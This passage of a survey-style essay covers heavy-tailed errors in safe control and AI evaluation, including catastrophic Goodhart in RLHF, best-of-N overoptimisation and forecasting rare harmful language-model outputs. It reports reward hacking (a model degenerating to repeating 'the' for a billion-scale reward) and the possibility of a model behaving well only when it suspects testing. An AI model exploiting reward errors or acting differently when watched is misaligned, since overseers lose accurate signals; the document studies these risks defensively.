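The fitting method has a built-in limit too. It estimates the shape parameter from the mean Y and variance S² of the excesses over the threshold, as

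ξ = 1/2 − Y²/(2S²)

This is below one half for any data, so the method always gives an estimated tail index above 2, which implies a finite variance. If the true index were 1.5, more data would not correct the estimate.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fitted tail in a safety constraint. They mention an earlier method by Somayaji and colleagues that uses extreme value theory to make a learner more averse to risk but doesn't enforce a limit. Their algorithm, EVO, adds a margin to the mean cost of an episode and requires the total to stay below a limit. The margin is a high quantile of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the costs above the mean.

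The experiments with EVO used eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four, a simple robot or car had to reach goals without entering hazards, or circle without leaving an area. In the others, simulated bodies such as an ant and a humanoid had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. The baselines included CPO, which limits only the mean cost, WCSAC, which assumes a Gaussian tail, and two methods designed to avoid all violations. EVO's average cost reached the permitted range quickly and stayed there. WCSAC exceeded the limit substantially in two tasks, and CPO did so in at least one.

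Gao and colleagues report one score for each method, the average return divided by the violation rate plus a constant, and don't report violation rates separately. EVO had the best score in seven of the eight tasks, but in three of those its lead over the next method was only about 1% to 2%.

It's doubtful that much of this comes from modelling the tail. They fitted the distribution to about 20 samples, so if the true value of ξ were one third, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3. They also used the mean as the threshold, which is low for a theory about rare events. When they replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the policy still met the constraint but earned less reward. The extra margin may therefore explain much of the safety, and the fit may mainly have kept the margin from being larger than necessary. Their "zero violation" theorem also concerns the expected cost,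 so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

### What a simulated tail can show

Most of these experimenters simulated noise from a distribution they chose themselves. Such a simulation can reveal an error in the proof or the code if a method fails more often than its guarantee allows under noise that meets its assumptions. It can also show how conservative the method is, but not whether a real sensor or floor produces noise with the chosen tail.

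Simulations could test heavy tails much harder than these did. An experimenter could compare Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm with the standard one by setting R to the noise's true standard deviation and keeping that standard deviation constant while lowering the degrees of freedom from 30 to 3. Any increase in violations would come from the tail. The new algorithm should get a finite set of recorded errors, as an engineer would, instead of unlimited samples from the true distribution.

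Experiments could also test much smaller allowed failure probabilities. Those with Student-t noise all used 10%, where the shape of the tail matters least. At the 1.3 milliseconds per command that Teuwen and colleagues report, three million runs of 20 steps would take about 22 hours. If none failed, this would support a failure probability of at most one in a million for the simulated noise.

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a filter under real disturbances by sending a four-legged robot along a three-metre course with a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. They measured the disturbances over 5,000 steps on the course and built the filter from the data, assuming the disturbances were bounded. Without a filter, or with one that ignored disturbances, the robot repeatedly slid out of the safe area. With their filter,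 it succeeded in four out of five runs. At 95% confidence, one failure in five runs is compatible with a failure probability of up to 66%.

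## Language models trained on rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Training a language model can make large scoring errors more common, because it favours answers with high scores, including those scored too high. By contrast, a slippery ramp produces the same disturbances whatever the robot is built to do.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model trained on human judgements. The score U of an answer is its true value V plus an error X. To limit the harm from X, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

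E[U] − λ·KL(π, π₀)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π₀ is the starting model's, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. It is large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave, which are also the answers on which the reward model is least reliable.

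Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty limits the harm depends on the tail of the error distribution.

### A large reward for a small penalty

Their argument constructs a policy (a distribution over answers) that exploits the error.

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep their proportions to one another, and scale all other answers down slightly.
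3. Each of the favoured answers is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(U > t)). If the reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

Since c can be any number, the average reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty. A language model can carry out this policy because a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over answers. If true value has a light tail, its average barely changes when the divergence is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

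Suppose the starting model's errors follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 and a minimum of 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−3). Errors above t average 1.5t. The table shows what happens when a policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
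| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99,999 times out of 100,000. If true value is Gaussian, a divergence of 0.0003 can raise its average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Moving the threshold to 100 million while keeping the probability at 0.001% raises the reward gain to 1,500 but the divergence only to 0.0004.

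As with the Kullback-Leibler sets of distributions described earlier, it costs little to make a nearly impossible event merely rare.

### Light-tailed errors

For any positive s, the average error under the new policy satisfies

E_π[X] ≤ (KL(π, π₀) + ln E₀[exp(sX)])/s

where E₀ is an average under the starting model. For a heavy tail, the mean on the right is infinite for every s, so the inequality gives no limit. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s limits the rise to σ√(2·KL). Gaining 15 from an error with a standard deviation of one then costs a divergence of at least 112, and with an exponential error it costs at least 12.

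Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimisation can succeed. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as developers reduce λ. When V and X are Gaussian, the optimal policy splits the gain in reward between them in proportion to their variances. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 for V and 1 for X, 80% of any gain in reward is a gain in true value.

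The theorem requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as Gaussian tails do, which is a slightly stronger condition than being light-tailed. This is necessary because, with an exponential tail, the objective has no maximum once λ is small enough.

Independence is the more doubtful condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard Gaussian and the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, but only for answers with V between −1 and 1. All other answers have no error. An extremely high reward then nearly always comes from a mediocre answer, and as developers select for ever higher rewards, the average true value levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as zero.)

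Some kinds of dependence between true value and error are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if the two are jointly Gaussian and value has the larger variance, selecting for high scores still raises true value without limit, however correlated they are. They also construct a case in which large heavy-tailed errors occur mainly on bad answers. Selection then drives true value to its minimum, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi measure selection by the score an answer must reach, and by that measure true value declines faster when the tail is lighter. If selection is measured by the share of answers that pass, the decline in their example is the same for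 every tail index.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not reach them. In the Pareto example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers, so a training run that samples ten million answers has a 1% chance of producing one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case true value may grow too.

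A reader replying to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the theorem, objected that rewards large enough to change the policy would be easy to notice as outliers. The post had described such a policy as impossible to distinguish from the starting model by watching its actions, and the post's author changed this to "difficult". The author's remaining worry was about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

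Training can find a heavy-tailed error if a series of small steps leads to it. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. By the end, it wrote little besides "the", and its reward exceeded a billion. Limiting the size of the reward would have prevented this.

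They also tested best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. With simulated Gaussian errors, the true value of the selected answer rose steadily as N increased to 65,536. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually peaked when N was between about 100 and 1,000, then declined. The decline is another example of the single-big-jump principle, since the highest score usually belongs to the answer with the largest error.

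### Measured tails of reward models

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator should settle on a value for a power law, but it did not for Llama's texts.

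Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the log-probability of Llama writing it was about −1,340. Giving this answer 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence. An exploit can raise the average reward substantially at a small divergence only if its reward is large relative to the size of its log-probability, and this one's reward was tiny by comparison.

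Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found something similar with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They sampled 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and a Gaussian closely fitted the upper tail of the scores for both. They extrapolated from this fit to predict the best score from many more samples.

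These measurements are evidence against a common heavy tail, but they leave several possibilities open. By the 3/n rule, 16,000 ordinary scores show only that unseen kinds of answer make up less than about one in 5,000, if we treat the texts as independent, and the theorem concerns much rarer answers. The scores also measure the reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues note that a light-tailed reward could in principle hide a heavy-tailed error offset by a heavy-tailed true value, although they consider this unlikely. Finally, a reward model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded, but like the sensor's errors they can still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

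*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit for best-of-N selection. If two reward models differ only in the top fraction q of their scores, the average true value of the answers they select differs by at most N·q times the range of true values. A defect in the top millionth therefore barely changes the average true value until N approaches a million, and no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at values of N larger than the set. In the paper's simulations, for example, true value declined before N reached 512 when the errors followed Student-t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

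### Harm without a heavy tail

Researchers have found that selecting by a reward model's scores can go wrong even when the scores look light-tailed. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, too much optimisation reduced true quality. Kwa and colleagues later suggested that this happened because the reward models' errors were not independent of true quality.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, measured one such dependence. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems whose correct answers are known. In about 71% of the cases they examined, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, wrong answers start to win at roughly

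N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, selection begins to favour them at about 260 samples. If theirs is 1.1, it takes more than 10²¹.

With the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over all problems rose from 33% to 39% as N went from 32 to 8,192. This average hides a drop from 16% to 5% on the problems where selection backfired. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy-tailed score does no harm if correct answers dominate the tail.

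Gui and colleagues found fewer failures, and only in code generation, but the public dataset they used had 32 answers per prompt, too few to show much about larger N. They also prove that if Gaussian errors are largest on bad answers, picking the highest-scoring of many answers can do worse than picking one at random.

### Other penalties and other rewards

The Rényi divergence penalises large probability ratios more heavily than the Kullback-Leibler divergence does, so limiting it rules out the exploits with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the Pareto example, as the threshold rises from 100 to a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 18.4, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that capping a Rényi divergence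 limits the gain in reward when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws do not.

The main experiment used a reward made artificially heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the answers' scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, those scores rose and levelled off. Every penalty had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they were stronger. In a second experiment, training could exploit weaknesses in an unmodified reward model. That model's scores then became heavy-tailed, and the results for both kinds of penalty were similar to those in the main experiment.

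The proof assumes a cap on the divergence, but the experiments subtract the divergence from the reward instead. With subtraction, a policy in the Pareto example can still move all its probability beyond t, gaining about 1.5t for a penalty of only 3λ·ln t. Such a policy would be easy to notice, because every answer would be extreme. A chi-squared penalty prevents this exploit if the reward has finite variance. It is closely related to the divergence of order 2 but has no logarithm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that this penalty often prevented reward hacking better than the Kullback-Leibler penalty in five test environments, including one with a language model.

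Developers could also cap the ratio π/π₀ directly, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests. If no answer may become more than 100 times as likely as before, the reward in the Pareto example can rise by at most 5.5, the gain from always choosing among the top 1% of answers.

Another option is to bound the reward. A score based on a rubric, or fixed list of criteria, is bounded if the weights are fixed, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. The score can still be inaccurate for the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which studies rubric-based rewards, argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy at high reward values. In its analysis, a reward with this flaw can look acceptable at a small divergence and fail as the divergence grows.

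Bounding is also unsuitable for some tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its developers clipped its rewards. They expect heavy tails to be more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes. The reward models that researchers have measured so far score text, so their light tails are only weak evidence that the rewards of an agent rewarded for its profits would have light tails too.

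## Forecasting rare failures of language models from small tests

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users then send it billions a day. If the model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test prompts, the 3/n rule implies with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about three in a thousand. At a billion prompts a day, a model within that limit could still give about three million dangerous answers daily.

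*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. To forecast such failures, developers need to learn more from each test prompt than whether one answer was acceptable.

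### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model normally chooses each word at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this randomness by giving five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. For each request, they compared a single answer, built from the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

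| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, then, the probability of a harmful answer is small but not zero. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up over many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. But the judge flagged at least one of Olmo's answers on only 17.9% of requests. If the judge's false-alarm rate was the same for every model, it was at most about one in 50,000, and false alarms would explain only a small part of the 74% for Llama.

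The probability of harm also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning, and the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how often harm will occur when many users ask the same thing in their own words.

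### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the prompt produces the bad behaviour. The method has four steps.

1. Measure p for each of the m test prompts.
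2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, for a deployment of n prompts, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The double logarithm spreads out the probabilities at both ends.

| Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
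|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 20.7 | −3.0 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | −2.6 |
| one in a thousand | 6.9 | −1.9 |
| 10% | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.6 |

On this scale, a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19 at one prompt in a million. The worst of a million prompts should therefore have a p of about 6.5%, and the worst of a billion about 45%.

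However, a slope estimated from ten scores would typically be off by about a third, as with the Hill estimator at k = 10. For the worst of a million prompts, an error of that size changes the forecast from 6.5% to either 2% or 16%, depending on the direction of the error.

A probability can't exceed 1, but the score ψ has no upper limit, so it can have a heavy tail. The straight line assumes that this tail falls exponentially. If the tail is heavier than that, scores rise faster than the line as the deployment grows, and the worst prompts become dangerous sooner than forecast. The limit of 1 on the probability doesn't prevent serious failures, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer half the time is already one.

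Extreme value theory partly supports the line. If the scores follow the Gumbel law, the tail is nearly straight over short distances. But that law also covers Gaussian and lognormal scores, whose tails gradually curve away from any line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They defined p as the probability that a model would respond to a prompt with one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

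For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p, which is the same as fitting a Gaussian to the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

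For the highest p, the line was off by a factor of about 50 on average and the lognormal fit by about 250. The lognormal fit was also too low more often, in 72% of cases compared with 34% for the line. A Gaussian understated the warehouse sensor's far tail too. Here, though, the lognormal fit uses all the scores, most of which come from harmless prompts, while the line uses only the highest scores. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the assumed shape from the effect of using different data.

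The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast errors would then be far from Gaussian, and a developer couldn't treat the average error, about a factor of 50, as a reliable margin.

The last row of the table concerns the combined risk over many prompts. Small probabilities add up, as they did over the robot's thousand readings, and Jones and colleagues found that this risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high p.

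They also tried two settings closer to real use. In one, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a telltale keyword, instead of relying on one fixed sentence. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but a probability measured this way is either zero or at least 0.2%, which limits how large the error can be. In the other, they varied the instructions a developer might give the model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they forecast how often such instructions would make the model choose the bad option, the line's average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the lognormal fit.

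The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both used prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, and a wrong slope or a curved tail causes larger errors the further the line extends.

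### Why a forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts.

The first is sampling noise, which has the same distribution for every model apart from its scale. It tends to make the forecast too high. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity. This may be why the line was too high in about two thirds of the earlier forecasts.

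The second part is curvature, which, unlike the noise, depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than an exponential, because they level off below the line, and too low if they have a heavier tail.

The third part comes from kinds of input missing from the test. Suppose 0.32% of prompts belong to a rare and dangerous kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. This is the language-model version of the hidden tail, and fitting a better curve to the same ten scores would not fix it.

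To see whether forecasts are too high or too low in practice, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score depended on the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast for a deployment only eight times as large (2,050 prompts), and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

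The eleven results are not independent, since the models belong to two families and share a source of prompts. An offensive first word is also a mild failure. But the contrast with the earlier experiments is worrying. In those experiments, a single model wrote all the prompts about a substance from one instruction, so a test of 1,000 probably contained most kinds of prompt. Prompts from real users are more varied. If that explains the difference, the method is least reliable for the prompts a deployed model receives.

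### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only the common inputs can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. In training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

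In one of the two main experiments, a password game, a small language model had to keep a secret when given prompts meant to extract it, and a rare kind of prompt was especially effective. In the other, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and 14 on new layouts, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of about 8 and 4.

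Training can make a model's failures easier to predict by making them more likely. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on a fixed split without a safeguard, the squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method prevents most of this by using only adjustments that would lower a score.

With that safeguard, the model's highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training directly against leaks lowered it about as much, but cut the squared forecast error by a factor of less than 6. At such tiny probabilities, the better forecast has little practical value, because even a thousandfold error wouldn't change anyone's decision. In the grid, ordinary training for higher returns improved the forecast as much as the new method did when the forecasts weren't corrected. With a simple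 correction, the new method improved the forecast by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26.

A second version of the method is designed to change the model as little as possible. The risk remains larger, so the forecast matters more. This version cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In the password game, the highest leak probability also fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average.

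Training a model against a score can also lower the score without lowering the risk. The score in the password game covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first word, and after training none did. If we treat the replies as independent, this puts the leak rate below about one in 2,700, but that bound is far too loose to confirm the tiny probabilities calculated for the first word.

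The greatest limitation is that the training inputs included the rare, dangerous kind. The experiments show that developers can make a model's behavior on a known danger match the forecast, even when a later test contains no examples of it, but not that the training has any effect on dangers nobody has thought of. The safety gain came from lowering the scores on inputs the developers already had, and the model may be no safer or more predictable on other inputs.

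### Sampling from an altered model

All these forecasts require an estimate of p for each prompt. When p is one in 10,000, collecting 50 harmful answers takes about 500,000 samples. Importance sampling reduces this cost. The researchers sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If π(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) is the altered copy's, then

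p = E_q[w(y)·1(y is harmful)], with w(y) = π(y)/q(y)

where E_q is an average over the altered copy's answers, and the second factor is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

In the ideal case, every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same factor. If that factor is 1,000 and p is one in 10,000, a tenth of the altered copy's answers are harmful. About 50 of 500 samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is typically within about 13% of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need about a thousand times as many answers for the same accuracy.

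Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires. The gap exists partly because real alterations raise the probability of some harmful answers much more than others, which makes the weights uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per word, so small differences accumulate and the weights can become heavy-tailed.

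Importance sampling can replace the problem of rare events with the problem of heavy-tailed weights. Suppose an answer has 100 words and the logarithm of each word's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The logarithm of the answer's weight then has a standard deviation of 3, and the weights are roughly lognormal. Half of the total weight comes from the heaviest answers, about 1 in 740. A sample of 500 answers has an even chance of including none of these. If it includes none, the estimate will probably be much too low, and the sample may not reveal the error.

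This makes the smallest published estimates hard to trust. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests that produced no harmful ones, so they didn't verify probabilities far below one in 10,000. They estimated a probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 and 1.5 in a thousand for a reworded version. The first estimate may be right, or the altered copy may have missed the most likely kinds of harmful answer.

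Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen requests, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random into a test set and a deployment set only about twice as large, so most requests must have had rewordings in both. The experiment therefore didn't test the forecasts on new kinds of request or over a large jump in scale.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, using two small models and more than 300 events for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities. They trained the altered copy to produce the event while monitoring how evenly the weights were spread. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate,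 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were accurate to within a factor of about 16. The events in that family were simple ones about which words appeared in the text, and it is much harder to define and check whether an agent has carried out a harmful plan.

Both methods require access to the model's weights and work by making the failure happen. Schwarzer and Niekum object that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, even in a test.

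### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without causing one or even finding an input that would. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that if a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, it might make a mistake so rarely that no search would find one, but its internal workings could still reveal that the mistake was possible.

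*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates the idea with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but if we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as one in 2²⁵⁶.

The same logic could apply to a catastrophe that requires several internal conditions at once. In the centre's example, a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 features of the model are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends on the features being independent, because if one cause activated all 20, the probability would be 1%.

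Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a language model, given random text, would rank a particular word as the most likely next word. They used three small models and found the true probabilities from about four billion samples. These ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the word, did best. A method that split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent came second. Fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the word's score and the highest score was barely better than giving the same answer for every word.

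The ranking depends partly on how the estimates are scored. Many estimates were exactly zero, which would count as an infinite error, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't know these probabilities. On the same benchmark without the adjustment, methods that searched for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest words. The independence method tended to overestimate, so it did best when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates.

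Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that simulates the model's internal activity and approaches the rare event in a series of less rare steps. It had the lowest error in most comparisons that treated over- and underestimates about equally. The method assumes a distribution for the activity, and its median error during tuning was about five times higher with a Gaussian than with a Student-t. Some of its estimates were still far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a mismatch between the assumed distribution and the activity's tails.

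According to its *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center in 2025 adopted the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs from its weights more accurately than random sampling can. It has reached this goal for one kind of network. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for wide, simple networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training. Using as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N is a million, that is a probability of one in a hundred million, and a million samples would almost certainly miss an event that rare.

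The method starts from a Gaussian approximation to the activity in each layer and corrects for the simplest departures from it. In a trained network, more complicated departures can matter much more, and the method does not yet handle them. It is far from working on language models, which have billions of parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, and the group says that matching random sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough".

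The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that the group launched to improve its estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest also concerns random networks. Its second phase closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

Even a method that worked on trained networks would need a description of the prompts users will send and a precise definition of a catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme, reports that the group has spent very little time on describing the prompts and little recent effort on defining a catastrophe.

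## How satellite navigation bounds heavy-tailed errors

Engineers have certified satellite navigation for aircraft approaches at failure probabilities of around one in ten million, even though its errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. They replace the error distribution with a simpler one chosen to be worse, called an overbound, rather than trying to learn the exact shape of the tail. They also add separate checks for faults that the overbound doesn't cover.

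A receiver measures its distance, or range, to several satellites by timing their radio signals, then calculates its position from those ranges. Each range has an error because the satellite's clock or reported orbit may be slightly wrong, the atmosphere delays the signal, and part of the signal may arrive late after bouncing off a building (multipath). Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004), in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*, describe how ground stations measure the errors they share with nearby users and broadcast corrections for them. The stations also broadcast a bound on the errors that remain, usually as a standard deviation for each satellite.

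### One landing decision

In aviation, δ is called the integrity risk. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the position error exceeds its assumed bound during a specified period. This bound is called the protection level, and the receiver repeatedly recalculates it during the approach. The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for the operation.

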